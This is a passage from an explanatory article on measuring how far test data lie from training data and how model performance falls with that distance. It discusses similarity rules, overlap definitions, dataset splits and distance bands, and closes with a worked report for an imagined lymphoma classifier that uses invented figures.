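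Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for a related case. The training functions lie in a flat subspace with r dimensions, and the test functions lie in another that is tilted by an angle θ. For a simplified network with unlimited examples, the expected squared error is

r sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 0.33 at 15°, 1.25 at 30°, 2.5 at 45° and 5 at 90°. It rises smoothly, so no angle stands out as a threshold.

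If the training functions come from two perpendicular subspaces instead, the error can be close to the noise level at every angle between them, even though the training data contain no functions at those angles. A follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows that the error depends on the angle again once the test functions leave the span of the training functions, which is the set of all functions that can be built by scaling and adding them. The span is a natural boundary in this theory, but the error rises only a little when test functions are just outside it. The span also doesn't explain the 120° transition, since even a narrow cap spans all ten dimensions.

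### The curve still needs a definition of similarity

A curve removes the need to choose a single distance threshold, but it still requires a similarity rule. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues compared many rules on six sets of molecules and found that none was best for all six. They prefer rules that cover a wide range of similarity and show performance rising steadily with it. No rule met the second condition on one small, unbalanced dataset, and they excluded that dataset from the later comparison. Checking for a steady rise is sensible, but it uses the models' performance to choose the distance measure, so a steady decline in performance as distance increases isn't independent evidence that distance makes prediction harder.

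Researchers also define "overlap" differently. Ektefaie and colleagues define it as the share of test items with a relative in the training set. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) applies SPECTRA to patients' records but defines overlap as the share of training items with a relative in the test set. If one of 1,000 training patients resembles all 100 test patients, and no other training patient resembles any of them, the overlap is 100% by the first definition and 0.1% by the second.

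The definition matters for a recent criticism of common splitting methods. *Chemical space separation* (Reimer, Do and Green, 2026) compared random splits of eight molecular datasets with two methods meant to give more distant test sets. One keeps molecules with the same scaffold, or core structure, together, and the other groups them by position on a UMAP map. On three datasets, neither method gave significantly lower overlap than a random split. A likely reason is that changing one atom in a ring can create a new scaffold, and if nearly every molecule has its own scaffold, a scaffold split is close to a random one.

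Reimer and colleagues define overlap as the average similarity over all pairs of training and test molecules, so a few close matches barely change it. If a test molecule has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 1,000 training molecules, replacing one of them with a molecule nearly identical to the test molecule raises the average only to 0.101. A scaffold split could therefore remove many near-duplicates without visibly changing the average.

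They also compared the models' performance, and found significant differences between scaffold and random splits in only 5 of 34 cases. This is weak evidence that the splits are equally hard. If a model has one result for each of the five splits of each kind, their test can't give a p-value below 0.8%. Correcting for 34 comparisons raises this minimum to 27%, so such a model could never reach significance. All five significant cases came from one deep network, and in one of them it did better on the scaffold splits.

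### Shrinking datasets and repeated training

SPECTRA lowers the overlap by deleting data, as in the example where 800 training proteins became 80. A model may do worse at the low-overlap end of the curve because the test items are far from the training data, because it has less data to learn from, or both. Reimer and colleagues call this a considerable drawback and found that results varied more at low overlap. Researchers could separate the two effects by also training on random subsets of the same sizes, as Sun and colleagues did in their study of tropical cyclones.

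The method of Fernández-Díaz and colleagues keeps every item and assigns whole groups of linked items to either the training set or the test set. With the 100 protein families, it would put 80 families in the training set and 20 in the test set, keeping all 1,000 proteins with no overlap between the sets. Real datasets rarely divide so cleanly. Chains of similar molecules can join most of a dataset into one group, which makes a strict split impossible. The method also fills the test set with the smallest groups first, so the test items are unusually isolated.

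The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Ektefaie and colleagues argue that evaluation deserves as much computing as training, but few groups could train a large language model 63 times. Fine-tuning an existing model on each split takes less computing but does not control for the data the model was trained on earlier. The area under ESM2's curve ranged from 0.26 to 0.91 across five datasets, and it was larger for datasets that resembled ESM2's original training data.

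It takes less computation to train one model and divide its test items into bands by their distance from the training data. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) does this with ten equal bands for models that detect security flaws in software. *CaliPPer* (2026), which concerns predictions of molecular binding, uses four to eight bands and reports both the correlation between distance and performance and the loss per unit of distance. The correlation should be interpreted cautiously because it is calculated from so few points. With four bands, it has to be stronger than −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

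### A worked report

With bands, researchers can also report a single test without calling it in- or out-of-distribution. The report below is for an imagined test of a lymphoma classifier at a second hospital, with invented figures. Its entries add the size of the shift to Farquhar and Gal's template, which covers the scope.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 8,000 training slides and 1,000 held-out slides from the first hospital; 1,000 test slides from the second; one slide per patient |
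| Representation | Hue, brightness, cell size, nucleus size and nucleus density, standardised on the training slides |
| Distance | Proxy A-distance of 1.44 with a linear classifier (95% interval 1.35 to 1.53); 0.04 ± 0.12 between two random sets from the first hospital |
| Cut-off | The 95th percentile of the distance from the first hospital's held-out slides to their nearest training slide |
| Test slides beyond the cut-off | 33% (95% interval 30% to 36%), compared with 5% of held-out slides |
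| Inputs that shifted | Hue by 2.0 standard deviations and brightness by 0.8; the others by less than 0.1, with nearly unchanged correlations |
| Accuracy | 89% at the second hospital, 95% at the first |

The cut-off resembles the one for the area of applicability, but here it only helps describe the test. The next table gives accuracy by band. The percentiles again refer to the first hospital's held-out slides.

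| Distance to nearest training slide | First hospital: slides | First hospital: accuracy | Second hospital: slides | Second hospital: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 50th percentile | 500 | 96% | 150 | 95% ± 3 |
| 50th to 95th | 450 | 94% | 520 | 93% ± 2 |
| 95th to 99th | 40 | 88% | 180 | 87% ± 5 |
| Above the 99th | 10 | Too few slides | 150 | 72% ± 7 |

In the first three bands, accuracy is nearly the same at both hospitals, so the second hospital's lower overall score probably comes mainly from its larger share of distant slides. Since hue shifted most, correcting the colours would be a sensible first remedy.

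Readers who prefer another cut-off can apply it. A cut-off at the 99th percentile puts 15% of the test slides outside, and one at the median puts 85% outside. A third hospital can use the bands to estimate the classifier's accuracy on its own slides before anyone has diagnosed them. If 40%, 45%, 10% and 5% of its slides fall into the four bands, the expected accuracy is about 92%. This estimate assumes that its slides are as hard as the second hospital's at the same distance and that its pathologists use the same criteria.
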